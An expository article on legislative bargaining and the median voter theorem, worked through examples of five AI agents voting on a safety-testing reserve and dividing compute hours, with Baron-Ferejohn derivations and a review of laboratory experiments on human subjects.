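# Bargaining and voting among AI agents over shared rules: when patient proposers reach the median outcome

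## Agents, a rule to choose and the median

Legislative bargaining is a branch of game theory about groups that reach a single decision by making proposals and voting on them. Economists and political scientists developed it to explain budgets, coalition governments and committee decisions, but it applies wherever several decision-makers have a procedure for reaching a decision that binds them all. Software agents that share a resource fit that description, and so do AI companies negotiating a common safety requirement. In each case, researchers can use the theory to try to predict which rule will pass.

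The standard model comes from *Bargaining In Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989), which traces outcomes to the formal rules on who may make proposals and how the group decides on them. *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining* (Eraslan and Evdokimov, 2019) surveys the thirty years of extensions that followed. An older and much simpler prediction is that the group will end up with whatever its middle member wants, regardless of procedure.

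### Five agents and one number

Suppose five AI agents, A to E, share a computing cluster and must decide what percentage of it to set aside for safety testing. Each agent has an *ideal point*, the percentage that its objective or its operator's instructions rank first. The ideal points are 10 for A, 20 for B, 40 for C, 70 for D and 90 for E.

The agents have *single-peaked preferences* if each likes a number less the further it lies from its ideal point in either direction. C then ranks 50 above 60 and 30 above 20. Single-peakedness alone does not determine how C compares 30 with 60, which lie on opposite sides of its ideal point. The assumption is natural for quantities. Vlek (2009) gives the example of the legal school-leaving age in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the economist who introduced the idea. A percentage of a cluster is a similar quantity.

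The *median* is the ideal point with no majority of agents on either side of it. Here it is 40, with two agents below and two above, and C is the median agent. The *quota*, the number of yes votes a proposal needs, is a majority, or three of the five. With an even number of agents there can be two medians, so theorists need a tie-break. Cho and Duggan (2007), in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, give the casting vote to the agent whose ideal point is the lower median.

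The *status quo* is what applies until a proposal passes. In the first of two versions used below, the cluster stands idle until the agents agree, and every agent prefers 40 to an idle cluster. Economists call such a status quo *bad*. In the second, an old reserve of 5 percent stays in force. Agent A, whose ideal point is 10, much prefers 5 to 40 and so has no reason to hurry.

### Why 40 beats every other number

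If the agents vote between 40 and 30, C votes for 40, its ideal point. D and E also vote for 40 because 30 is further from their ideal points, so 40 wins by three votes to two. Every other number below 40 loses in the same way, since C, D and E all have ideal points at 40 or higher. If the agents vote between 40 and 50, A, B and C vote for 40, and they do the same against every other number above 40. No alternative can therefore get three votes against 40.

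Duncan Black (1948), in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, proved this for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences, and the result is now called the *median voter theorem*. The proof uses only each agent's ranking of the numbers, so it does not matter whether E finds 40 mildly disappointing or nearly worthless. Vlek also notes that no group of voters can get an outcome it likes better by voting against its real preferences. D and E, for example, already vote against 40 whenever the rival is higher, and they have only two votes however they use them.

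The result can also be stated in terms of the *core*, the set of rules that no coalition large enough to pass a proposal would unanimously replace with another. C, D and E would replace 30 with 40, and A, B and C would replace 50 with 40. No three agents agree on a replacement for 40, so the core contains only 40. With a quota of four, it would contain everything from 20 to 70.

Without single-peaked preferences, the core can be empty. Take three agents and the numbers 10, 40 and 90. The first agent ranks them 10, 40, 90 and the second ranks them 40, 90, 10. The third runs tests that are useless unless they get most of the cluster, so it ranks 90 first. It ranks 10 second and 40 last because 10 wastes less capacity. Then 10 beats 40, 40 beats 90, and 90 beats 10, each by two votes to one. Every number loses to another, so the core is empty. The core can also be empty when a rule has several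 parts, even if each agent's preferences are well behaved, because the median result does not extend beyond one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) observe in *Aggregation and Social Choice*.

### Where the proposals come from

Black's committee compares motions that already exist. "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions", he wrote. He imagined every motion being put to a vote against every other, with each member voting by its own ranking. Under that procedure 40 wins if it is among the motions, but the committee cannot adopt it if nobody proposes it.

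It is not obvious that anyone except C would propose 40, C's ideal point. Suppose A has proposed 10 and E may offer one alternative before the vote. E could win with 40. But if C cares only about distance, E could also win with 69, which is 29 points from C's ideal point, while 10 is 30 points away. E much prefers 69. An agent that thinks ahead looks for the number it likes best among those that will pass, and that may not be the number that would survive every possible challenge.

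Cho and Duggan see both a strength and a weakness in the theorem's lack of a specified procedure. Applied researchers can use the median as a prediction without modelling how a committee works. But unless they specify the game, they cannot tell whether strategic agents would produce the median, or which procedures would lead them there.

### The parts of a bargaining model

In Banks and Duggan's *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making* (2003), one agent is randomly selected each round as the *proposer* and names a number. All the agents then vote. If enough of them vote yes, the number becomes the rule and the game ends. Otherwise, the status quo applies for that round and the process starts again, with no limit on the number of rounds.

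An agent's *recognition probability* is the chance that it becomes the proposer in a given round. If the five agents have equal chances, each has a recognition probability of 0.2.

The model needs values as well as rankings to describe how an agent trades off one outcome against another. Each agent values a rule at 100 minus the rule's distance from the agent's ideal point, and an idle cluster is worth 0 to every agent.

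| Agent | Rule 10 | Rule 20 | Rule 40 | Rule 70 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ideal point 10) | 100 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| B (ideal point 20) | 90 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| C (ideal point 40) | 70 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| D (ideal point 70) | 40 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 80 |
| E (ideal point 90) | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |

The *discount factor* δ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an agreement for each round of delay. With δ = 0.9, a rule worth 100 to C today is worth 90 if it passes one round later and 81 after two rounds. Patient agents have a δ near 1.

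A *continuation value* is what an agent expects to get if the current proposal fails. Suppose C believes that the next round's proposer will propose its own ideal point and succeed, whichever agent it is. C then expects the average of 70, 80, 100, 70 and 50, which is 74, and one round of delay reduces that to 66.6. So C should vote now for any number from 6.6 to 73.4, because it values each of them at 66.6 or more. C would therefore vote for 70 if D proposed it.

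But C's own behaviour rules out the future it predicts. If C rejects everything above 73.4, E's proposal of 90 fails, because A and B dislike it even more than C does. In an equilibrium, an agent's predictions are consistent with its own behaviour.

In a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, no agent can gain by changing its strategy after any history of play, including histories that never occur. This last condition rules out empty threats. Suppose E threatens to reject every proposal below 80. If another agent proposes 40 and E's vote is decisive, voting yes gives E a certain payoff of 50, while voting no gives E its continuation value, which is about 46.7 in the equilibrium worked out below. E therefore does better to vote yes, and the other agents know this.

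A *stationary equilibrium* is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which proposals and votes ignore past rounds. An agent proposes the same number whenever it gets the chance, and it judges a proposal only on its content. That rules out grudges and rewards, and it makes the game simple enough to solve by hand. Let *r* be the largest distance from 40 that C will accept. C's vote is the one that matters, since A and B will support the low proposals and D and E the high ones. A would like to go lower than C allows, and D and E would like to go higher, so all three propose a number exactly *r* away from 40. B proposes 20 and C proposes 40. At the edge of what it accepts, C is indifferent between voting yes and waiting:

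100 − *r* = 0.9 × (100 − (3*r* + 20)/5)

The solution is *r* ≈ 29.6. C accepts anything from about 10.4 to 69.6, and the first proposal always passes. The group therefore adopts 10.4, 20, 40 or 69.6, depending on who proposes. The chance that it adopts the median, 40, is only one in five, even though these agents satisfy every assumption of Black's theorem.

### What patience means for software and for firms

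C concedes so much because waiting reduces the value of whatever it would get later by a tenth. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the discount factor, which raises the question of what that factor could represent when the bargainers are programs or companies.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) separates two reasons for settling early: a preference for having things sooner, and the risk that the talks will break down. For a software agent, the first reason mostly reflects losses from delay, such as idle hardware or jobs waiting in a queue. The second covers a crash, a lost connection or an operator who loses patience and ends the negotiation. If a breakdown leaves everyone with nothing, the discount factor δ is the fraction of value kept each round multiplied by the probability that the talks continue. A 1 percent loss of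 value per round and a 2 percent chance of breakdown give δ = 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97.

Banks and Duggan suggest that a legislator's discount factor could also represent the chance of re-election. For an AI agent, the counterpart would be the chance that its operator keeps it in the job for another round, provided that its objective gives no weight to what happens after it is replaced.

An agent's δ depends on the length of a round as well as on the agent's objective, so a faster protocol makes the same agent a more patient bargainer. If an agreement loses 1 percent of its value to an agent with each hour of delay, the agent's δ is about 0.9998 when the agents exchange proposals once a minute, but about 0.79 when every round has to wait a day for human approval.

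A firm negotiates more slowly. Suppose a safety agreement loses a tenth of its value to the firm for each year of delay, perhaps because a product launch depends on it. Then δ is about 0.974 if the parties meet quarterly and 0.9 if they meet annually. The talks might break down because a rival leaves or a regulator imposes its own rule.

Known deadlines do not fit this scheme so neatly. An agent with a fixed budget of messages may know which round is the last. In that round its continuation value is the value of the status quo. If the cluster would otherwise stay idle permanently, even A will vote for 90, which is worth 20 to it, so whoever proposes last gets its ideal point. A deadline that has the same small probability of falling in any round does fit the scheme, because it works like the risk of breakdown and lowers δ a little.

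It is also easy to confuse patience with a liking for the status quo. In Cho and Duggan's model, an agent that values the status quo at *u*(*q*) and the agreed rule at *u*(*x*) gets the following total when the rule passes in round *t*:

(1 − δ^(t−1)) × *u*(*q*) + δ^(t−1) × *u*(*x*)

The first part is the payoff the agent receives while it waits. With δ = 0.9, if the cluster is idle until the agents agree, A gets 70 from adopting a 40 percent reserve at once and 56.7 from adopting it in round 3. If the old reserve of 5 percent, which A values at 95, stays in force during the talks, the same delay raises A's total to about 74.8. A then gains by stalling, although its discount factor has not changed. A company that opposes a safety rule can be in the same position, and its willingness to talk for years would then not show that it is patient in the theory's sense.

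In the stationary equilibrium above, agents with a δ of 0.9 could choose a rule anywhere between 10.4 and 69.6. Cho and Duggan proved that this range shrinks to the median, 40, as δ approaches 1, provided that certain conditions hold. These conditions concern who may propose, how many votes a proposal needs, how the agents vote, and what kind of rule is at stake. AI agents or their developers may well fail to meet some of them.

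## Dividing a shared resource: the Baron-Ferejohn model

The median voter theorem applies only when the agents can line up the possible rules on a single scale. Many shared rules can't be lined up this way because they specify who gets how much. Suppose the five agents have settled their safety reserve and must now divide 1,000 hours of computing time on the rest of the cluster. Each agent wants as many hours as possible for itself and does not care how the others split the remainder. A division still needs three votes out of five. Baron and Ferejohn designed their 1989 model for this kind of problem, in their case legislators dividing a budget among their districts.

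### Why a division has no median

Each agent's ideal point is now the division that gives it all 1,000 hours, and none of the five ideal points lies between the others. Suppose the proposal is 200 hours each. A, B and C would rather take 333 each and leave D and E with nothing. But D could then propose 400 hours for A and 300 each for itself and E, and A, D and E would vote for that.

Every division can be beaten in the same way. Taking the hours from any agent that has some and spreading them over the other four makes all four better off, so the new division wins by four votes to one. The core is therefore empty. The agents' preferences singled out 40 percent for the safety reserve, but they don't single out a division of the hours, so any prediction has to come from the procedure.

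### The protocol

In Baron and Ferejohn's procedure, as in the bargaining over the safety reserve, a randomly drawn agent makes a proposal, the agents vote, and a new draw follows if the proposal fails. But the proposer now names a share for each agent, including itself, instead of a single number. The shares can add up to at most 1, the total amount available. The number of agents, *n*, is odd, and each has a recognition probability of 1/*n*. A proposal passes if a majority of the agents, including the proposer, votes yes. Nobody receives anything until a proposal passes, and delay reduces the value of every share through δ, as before.

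This procedure allows no amendments, so it has a *closed rule*. As Agranov (2020) notes in the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, the Baron-Ferejohn model extends Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of two-person bargaining to groups.

### The price of a vote

This short derivation of the stationary equilibrium follows Squintani's lecture slides *Models of Elections*. Assume that all agents use the same strategy and that proposers choose their partners at random. Let *v* be the share that an agent expects before the proposer is drawn in a round. In a stationary equilibrium, *v* is the same in every round.

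An agent that votes no can expect *v* one round later, which is worth δ*v* now, its continuation value. It therefore votes yes to any share of at least δ*v*. This assumes that agents vote as if their own vote were decisive. Otherwise, all five could vote yes to a terrible proposal because no single agent could stop it.

The proposer needs (*n* − 1)/2 votes besides its own. It offers δ*v* to that many agents, offers nothing to the rest and keeps what is left. To find *v*, consider what can happen to an agent in the draw. It becomes the proposer with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise another agent proposes, and it then has an even chance of being one of the partners:

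*v* = (1/*n*) × (1 − δ*v*(*n* − 1)/2) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (1/2) × δ*v*

The terms with δ*v* cancel, which leaves *v* = 1/*n*. That makes sense, because the first proposal passes and distributes everything, and identical agents must do equally well on average. A vote therefore costs δ/*n*, and the proposer keeps

1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*)

With five agents and δ = 0.9, the proposer gives two partners 0.18 each in return for their votes and keeps 0.64. If A proposes and chooses B and C as partners, A gets 640 hours, B and C get 180 each, and D and E get nothing. The proposal passes at once by three votes to two.

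B accepts 180 hours, less than an equal share, because waiting for the next round is worth no more. In that round, B would have a 20 percent chance of proposing and getting 640 hours, a 40 percent chance of getting 180 as a partner, and a 40 percent chance of getting nothing. The average is 200 hours, and the delay reduces its value to 180. A cannot gain by offering less, because the proposal would fail and leave A with the same expected value of 180. Adding a third partner would take another 180 hours from A's share for a vote that A doesn't need.

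The model predicts the sizes of the shares but not who gets them. Each of the five possible proposers can choose from six pairs of partners, so 30 divisions are equally likely.

### What patience changes

More patient agents demand a larger share in return for their votes, so patience lowers the proposer's share. With five agents, the proposer keeps 0.8 of the resource when δ is 0.5 and 0.64 when δ is 0.9. The proposer's share never falls below 0.6, and even as δ approaches 1, the five shares approach 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.

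The proposer's advantage has two sources. With δ = 0.9, its share of 0.64 consists of its own fifth, the two fifths that would have gone to the excluded agents, and 0.02 from each partner that would rather settle now than wait. Patience removes only the partners' contributions. The proposer can still exclude two agents, and if a partner asks for more than 0.2, the proposer can replace it with one of them. With the safety reserve, by contrast, every proposer needed C's vote.

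A larger group reduces the proposer's share, but reduces each partner's share much faster. With 51 patient agents, the proposer gets about 0.51 and each of its 25 partners gets about 0.02. The proposer gets 26 times as much as a partner, compared with three times in a group of five.

These predictions depend on stationarity. If five agents can punish each other for past proposals and δ is above 0.875, any division can be an equilibrium outcome, according to a result in Squintani's slides.

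### Whether other stationary equilibria exist

The derivation assumed that all agents behave alike, so it did not rule out other stationary equilibria with different payoffs. Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proved that whenever a proposal needs less than unanimous support, each agent's expected payoff is the same in every stationary equilibrium. The proof also covers agents with different recognition probabilities and discount factors, for whom the symmetric calculation does not work.

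Eraslan also showed that, among equally patient agents, a higher recognition probability never lowers an agent's expected payoff. When recognition probabilities are equal, a higher discount factor never lowers it either. This second result holds in a stationary equilibrium even though a patient agent demands a larger share for its vote, which gives proposers a reason to choose partners who will accept less.

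The agents' strategies can still vary, as *Veto players and equilibrium uniqueness in the Baron–Ferejohn model* (2016) points out. Suppose the five agents sit in a circle and each proposer always buys the votes of the next two. Each agent is then a partner for two of the other four, as often as under random choice, so it still expects a fifth of the resource. One group could therefore have fixed alliances and another random ones, with the same average payoffs in both. *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining* (Eraslan and McLennan, 2013) extended the payoff result to any system of winning coalitions, including systems in which different proposers need different sets of supporters.

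### When agents can amend a proposal

Baron and Ferejohn also analysed an *open rule*. After the first agent makes its proposal, a second draw picks another agent, who can either endorse the proposal, which brings it to a final vote, or offer an amendment. In the original game, the agents then vote on whether the amendment should replace the proposal. The winning version has to wait for the next round, where it may be amended again.

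An agent requires a larger share to endorse a proposal than to vote for it, because endorsing means giving up the chance to become the proposer. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, solve a simplified version in which an amendment replaces the proposal immediately. For five agents with δ = 0.9, their equations give a share of about 0.27 for an endorsement, compared with 0.18 for a vote under the closed rule. The proposer gives two agents that share each and keeps about 0.46. The proposal passes if the draw picks one of those two, but if it picks one of the other two, that agent amends the proposal to give itself the 0.46.

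The chance of an amendment is therefore one half in each round, and agreement comes one round late on average. The division is more equal than under the closed rule, but delay reduces the total value by about 9 percent. Before the first draw, each agent expects about 0.18, compared with 0.20 under the closed rule. The proposer could avoid delay by giving every agent a large enough share to accept, but that makes sense only when delay greatly reduces the value of the resource. With five agents, a δ of 0.3 or less is low enough.

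For larger groups, Britz and Gersbach disagree with the 1989 analysis, in which Baron and Ferejohn assumed that an agent willing to vote for a proposal would also endorse it. But an agent might prefer to amend a proposal if it gets the chance, and still vote for it if someone else endorses it. Proposers can exploit this by offering a few agents a large enough share to endorse the proposal and others only enough to vote for it.

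Baron and Ferejohn's reasoning implies that, with 51 patient agents, a proposer would offer 25 agents enough to endorse its proposal, and agreement would come one round late on average. Britz and Gersbach find that the proposer offers only seven agents enough to endorse, about 0.054 of the resource each. It offers another 18 agents about 0.020 each for their votes and keeps about 0.27. The average delay is just over six rounds. In groups of nine or more patient agents, the number of endorsers is roughly the square root of the group's size, so larger groups take longer to agree. With 51 agents and δ = 0.5, delay destroys two thirds of the expected value, and every agent would have been better off under the closed rule. Britz and Gersbach derive these results for one tractable class of stationary equilibria and do not rule out others.

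### What people do with 25 dollars

Economists have often tested the model on people, usually students playing for money. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) ran the first laboratory version with no fixed last round. Groups of five students divided $25, which shrank by a fifth after each failed round, so δ was 0.8. Every student wrote a proposal, and a die roll determined which one went to a vote. Some sessions used the closed rule and others the open rule, and students played the game up to 15 times with new identification numbers each time.

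The closed-rule prediction is $17 for the proposer, $4 for each of two partners and nothing for the other two students. In proposals that passed, the proposer took $8.30 on average and the next best-paid student got $6.62. But students did learn to exclude others, and in the last five games about 65 percent of closed-rule proposals gave the two worst-off students $2 or less between them. Students passed 53 of 55 first-round proposals, close to the prediction of no delay.

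Under the open rule, proposers took less ($6.21 on average in proposals that passed) and more proposals failed in the first round, as the theory predicts. But only about 25 percent failed, half the predicted rate, because proposers usually gave money to more than two other players.

Voters were one reason the predicted division did not occur. They rejected every first-round offer below $4, accepted about 70 percent of closed-rule offers from $4 to $4.99, and accepted nearly all offers of $5 or more. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that students used $5, an equal share of $25, as a rule of thumb for the minimum they should accept. Based on the voting records, a proposer who offered $5 to two students and kept $15 would have earned $13.38 on average. Yet even proposers who excluded two students kept only about $10.37 in the last five games.

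In a second experiment, students played 25 games with a graduate student who followed a computer algorithm to make increasingly lopsided proposals. Proposers' average demand rose to $12.05 in the last three games. The graduate student proposed $15 for the proposer and $5 for each partner three times, and it passed each time, but none of the other students copied it. When the graduate student proposed the predicted division or something close to it, none of the intended partners voted yes.

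### The pooled evidence

Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, collected data from majority-rule experiments on the model that were published through 2018. They kept the treatments in which all players had equal bargaining power and analysed the first ten games of each. The table compares the average share that first-round proposers claimed in games 6 to 10 with the share that the closed-rule formula predicts. The subjects in these treatments could not talk to each other.

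| Group size | δ | Predicted proposer share | Observed proposer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

Proposers claimed far less than predicted in every row. Their shares were closer to what they would get by dividing the money equally within the smallest majority, which is 0.50 in a group of three, 0.33 in a group of five and 0.25 in a group of seven. The observed share for groups of seven comes from a single study with 28 subjects.

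Patience made no clear difference to what proposers claimed. According to the formula, the total a proposer gives away is proportional to δ, so raising δ by 10 percent should raise that total by 10 percent. Baranski and Morton estimated a change of about −1 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Voters, however, were less willing to accept a given share when δ was higher. Agranov's survey reports a similar contrast. In an experiment by Fréchette and Vespa with a wide range of discount factors, about 90 percent of votes matched the theory's rule of accepting any share at least as large as the continuation value.

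The model predicts coalition sizes and delay more accurately. About 62 percent of proposals included exactly the number of people needed to pass, counting anyone offered a share below 5 percent as excluded, and groups accepted 85 percent of first-round proposals. But delay was more common when δ was high, while the model predicts immediate agreement at every δ.

Proposals after a failed round are harder to reconcile with the stationary equilibrium, in which past rounds don't matter. In groups of five, subjects who had voted against the first proposal later offered its proposer an average of 11 percent of the money and each of the others 17 percent. Subjects who had voted for it did not make this distinction. A proposer whose proposal fails therefore loses more than the model assumes, which gives proposers a reason to be generous in the first round. Baranski and Morton conclude that realistic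 models should drop the stationarity assumption.

A simple dislike of inequality would not explain the modest demands. Baranski and Morton cite Maria Montero's result that it can increase the proposer's predicted share, because a voter who hates being left with nothing will accept even less now to avoid that risk. They also discuss the gambler's fallacy as a possible explanation. If voters wrongly believe that the current proposer is unlikely to be drawn again, they overestimate their own chances of proposing in the next round and demand a larger share in return for their votes.

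Proposers' shares moved closer to the model's prediction when subjects could exchange messages before the proposal. The average share rose from 0.42 to 0.56 in groups of five with δ = 0.8, and from 0.52 to 0.61 in groups of three with δ = 1. Agranov describes the mechanism as an auction for places in the coalition, in which subjects privately told the proposer how little they would accept. Such messages have no role in the model because its agents can already calculate the least each member will accept. Even with communication, subjects still punished failed proposers, which is inconsistent with the stationary equilibrium.

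The source of the money also affects how it is divided. *Baron and Ferejohn Bargaining over an Endogenous Fund* (Baranski 2022) summarises experiments in which groups of five first contributed to a common fund, which the experimenter doubled, and then bargained over it. Proposers took 26 percent on average, compared with 40 percent when the experimenter supplied the money. All five members were included in 56 percent of divisions, compared with 10 percent when the experimenter supplied the money. In the stationary equilibrium, the proposer would take 60 percent in both cases, because contributions already made do not affect anyone's continuation value. Organisations that have jointly paid for a computing cluster may likewise not treat its computing time as a windfall.

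### Complexity and equal splits

Calculating a continuation value takes some effort, and people may divide a prize equally because they can't tell who is in a weak position. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* by having three people divide a prize by majority vote in games of one, two or three rounds. If every proposal failed, each person received a default payoff.

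Suppose A, B and C propose in that order, nobody loses anything by waiting, and the default payoffs are 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. In the third round, C would offer A 0.1 for its vote and keep 0.9, leaving B with nothing. In the second round, B would therefore need to offer A only 0.1, and C would get nothing. So C gains nothing by rejecting A's proposal in the first round, and A can win C's vote while keeping the entire prize, even though C has the highest default payoff.

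*Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) proved a general version of this result. The first proposer gets everything if the agents can always rule out, one round ahead, enough of the possible next proposers.

The experimenters recruited students at Caltech and at the University of California, Irvine, where average scores on standardised mathematics tests are lower. They analysed how the students played once they had experience with the game. They called an offer egalitarian if the shares of those included differed by no more than 5 percent of the prize, even if the third person got nothing.

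In one-round games, Caltech proposers who offered a share to just one other person always chose the weaker partner. They kept 77 percent of the prize on average, and 9 percent of these offers were egalitarian. In two-round games, proposers kept 69 percent on average when they chose the weaker partner. In the three-round games where theory identifies a weaker partner, they kept just over half, and 62 percent of the offers were egalitarian. In those games, a quarter of the offers to just one other person went to the stronger partner.

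The Irvine students moved towards equal splits sooner and further. In three-round games with a known order of proposers, up to 90 percent of their two-person offers to the weaker partner were equal splits, and they chose that partner only 54 percent of the time.

A fixed taste for fairness could explain why proposers' shares were low in general, but not why they fell as the games got longer. The voting records suggest that they fell because longer games were more complex. Fairness had no detectable effect on votes in one-round games at either university, but it did affect votes in three-round games at both. People in weak positions were also less likely to recognise their weakness in the longer games, so they turned down offers they should have accepted. Given how the others voted, a proposer who offered a weak partner nearly half the prize in a three-round game was close to maximising their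 own payoff.

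## Why patience moves a one-dimensional rule to the median

When five very patient agents divide computing time, the proposer still gets three times as much as either of its partners. Under the same protocol, patience removes almost all of the proposer's advantage when the agents instead choose a single number, such as the size of the safety reserve.

### Three agents on a line

A group of three agents is small enough to work out in full. The agents must choose a number between 0 and 1, and their ideal points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The value of a number to an agent is 1 minus the square of its distance from the agent's ideal point. For the agent at 0.5, for example, the outcome 0.5 has a value of 1, the outcome 0.6 has a value of 0.99, and an outcome of either 0 or 1 has a value of 0.75. The status quo is worth 0 to all three agents. Each agent has a one-in-three chance of proposing, and a proposal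 needs two votes to pass.

In a stationary equilibrium, the median agent accepts any number within some distance *d* of 0.5. The agent at 0 wants the lowest number that will pass, so it proposes 0.5 − *d*. The agent at 1 proposes 0.5 + *d*, and the median agent proposes 0.5. Before each draw, the median agent therefore expects a value of 1 with probability 1/3 and 1 − *d*² with probability 2/3, which averages 1 − 2*d*²/3. At the edge of its range, it is indifferent between voting yes and waiting a round:

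1 − *d*² = δ × (1 − 2*d*²/3)

Solving for *d*² gives

*d*² = 3(1 − δ)/(3 − 2δ)

| δ | *d* | Numbers that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

With a δ of 0.9, the median agent accepts everything, and each outer agent gets its ideal point whenever it proposes. With a δ of 0.999, no agent can pass a rule more than about 0.05 from the median. The group still has only a one in three chance of adopting exactly 0.5, but the other two possible outcomes are now close to it.

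The range also reflects what the median agent could get by waiting. It could reject every proposal until the draw picks it, and then propose 0.5. After a rejection, its turn comes three rounds later on average, and this plan is worth δ/(3 − 2δ) to it, which equals 1 − *d*², the value of a proposal at the edge of the range. With δ = 0.99, waiting for its turn lowers the median agent's payoff by about 3 percent compared with getting 0.5 immediately, so it accepts any proposal that lowers its payoff by less than that and rejects the rest.

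This argument assumes that the two outer agents cannot pass a number that the median agent rejects. If a proposal fails, the agent at 0 expects the next round to produce 0.5 − *d*, 0.5 or 0.5 + *d*, so it accepts any number up to √(*d*² + δ/4). With δ = 0.99, that is 0.526. By symmetry, the agent at 1 accepts anything from 0.474 upwards. The only numbers both accept are between 0.474 and 0.526, and these are also acceptable to the median agent, whose range is 0.33 to 0.67. The same holds for the other values of δ in the table, because √(*d*² + δ/4) is always smaller than 0.5 + *d*. Both outer agents also accept 0.5, so the median agent's proposal passes.

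The range shrinks rather slowly. Reducing the loss from waiting from 1 percent a round to 0.1 percent reduces *d* only to about a third, because an agent whose losses grow with the square of the distance loses little from small deviations. Agents whose losses are proportional to distance, like the five that shared the cluster, are less tolerant of small deviations. In their stationary equilibrium, the numbers that can pass run from about 35.2 to 44.8 with δ = 0.99, and from about 39.5 to 40.5 with δ = 0.999.

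The length of a round can change *d* a lot. If each agent again loses 1 percent of the value with each hour of delay, *d* is about 0.02 when the three agents exchange proposals once a minute. When every round waits a day for human approval, the median agent accepts any number from 0 to 1. For three firms that meet quarterly and lose a tenth of the value with each year of delay, *d* would be about 0.27.

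### Whose patience matters

The δ in the formula is the median agent's. If the median agent has a δ of 0.9 and the outer agents have 0.99, the median agent still accepts everything from 0 to 1, so the outer agents' patience doesn't moderate the result. If the median agent has a δ of 0.99 and the outer agents have only 0.8, the numbers that can pass run from 0.33 to 0.67, just as when all three have 0.99.

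A proposer's own patience hardly matters, because a proposer has no reason to wait. When the agent at 0 proposes 0.33, it gets a value of 0.89. If it waited for the next round, it would expect about 0.73, even with no discount for delay.

The outer agents' patience matters only when they vote. If their δ fell below about 0.75, the agent at 0 would accept some numbers above 0.67 rather than wait, and the agent at 1 could pass one of them without the median agent's vote. So patience moves the rule towards the median because patient voters are willing to reject an extreme proposal and wait. An operator that puts its agent under time pressure makes it more willing to accept proposals far from its own position, but barely changes what it can get as a proposer.

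A proposer choosing a point on a line can't replace a voter that asks for too much, as it could when dividing a resource. The

 agents on the proposer's side of the median are too few to form a majority, and the next easiest vote to win is the median agent's.

### Larger groups and other status quos

Banks and Duggan solve the model with squared distances for any odd number of agents *n* and for a status quo that is itself a number on the line. If *D* is the distance between the status quo and the median, agents with ideal points outside the range propose numbers at a distance *d* from the median, where

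*d*² = *D*² × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(*n* − 1)/*n*)

With *n* = 3 and *D* = 1, this is the formula for the three agents.

Larger groups need more patience. If the median agent has a one-in-*n* chance of proposing, it has to wait *n* rounds on average for its turn, so it loses more by holding out. Three agents with a δ of 0.99 stay within 0.17 of the median. A group of 51 facing an equally bad status quo might need a δ as high as 0.9994 to stay as close. The required δ can be lower if many agents have ideal points close to the median, since they will make moderate proposals.

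The formula also shows what happens when some agents like the status quo. Suppose the five agents again have ideal points at 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, but their losses grow with the square of the distance, and an old reserve of 5 percent stays in force until they agree. With δ = 0.99, *d* is about 7.7, so A and B propose 32.3, C proposes 40, and D and E propose 47.7. Agent A would much rather keep the old reserve, but C, D and E would vote against a proposal that low. If A's proposal fails, the next round will bring something close to 40 on average, so A does better to propose 32.3.

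The range is proportional to the distance between the status quo and the median. If the old reserve were 22.5 percent instead of 5, *d* would be half as large, and if it were 40 percent, *d* would be zero.

### What holds in every stationary equilibrium

These results don't depend on squared distances. According to Cho and Duggan, Banks and Duggan proved in 2000 that the set of proposals that can pass in any stationary equilibrium shrinks to the median as the agents become patient. That proof covered bad status quos. In their later paper, Banks and Duggan reach the same conclusion when the status quo is any rule on the line, provided all agents have the same discount factor. They also prove that there is always a stationary equilibrium in which every proposal passes.

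If the agents put some weight on the future and each has a chance to propose, a status quo away from the median does not survive. In a stationary equilibrium without delay, nobody proposes it, and it would fail if somebody did. If the status quo is already at the median, no other rule can replace it, however impatient the agents are. Some agents will always dislike the result, but a minority that benefits from a status quo away from the median can't preserve it by stalling.

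Stalling can occur in one special case, when the status quo is in the core. Banks and Duggan, in *A General Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, the published version of their paper, assume that agents are risk averse and show that delay in one dimension is possible only in this case. A risk-averse agent prefers getting a rule for certain to a gamble that averages out to the same rule. Its utility is *strictly concave*, as 1 minus the squared distance is.

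The 2003 version gives an example in which, without risk aversion, a round can end without agreement. One agent wants 0, two want 1, and the status quo is 0. Each agent's loss is proportional to the distance between the outcome and the number it wants. With δ = 0.9, the two agents at 1 accept only numbers of at least about 0.86, because they expect to get 1 as soon as the draw picks one of them to propose. The agent at 0 then gets the same expected value from proposing 0.86 as from making a proposal that the others will reject, so it may propose 0. In that equilibrium, each round has a one-in-three chance of ending without agreement. If one of the agents at 1 were risk averse, it would accept slightly less than 0.86 to avoid the gamble, and the agent at 0 would make that offer instead.

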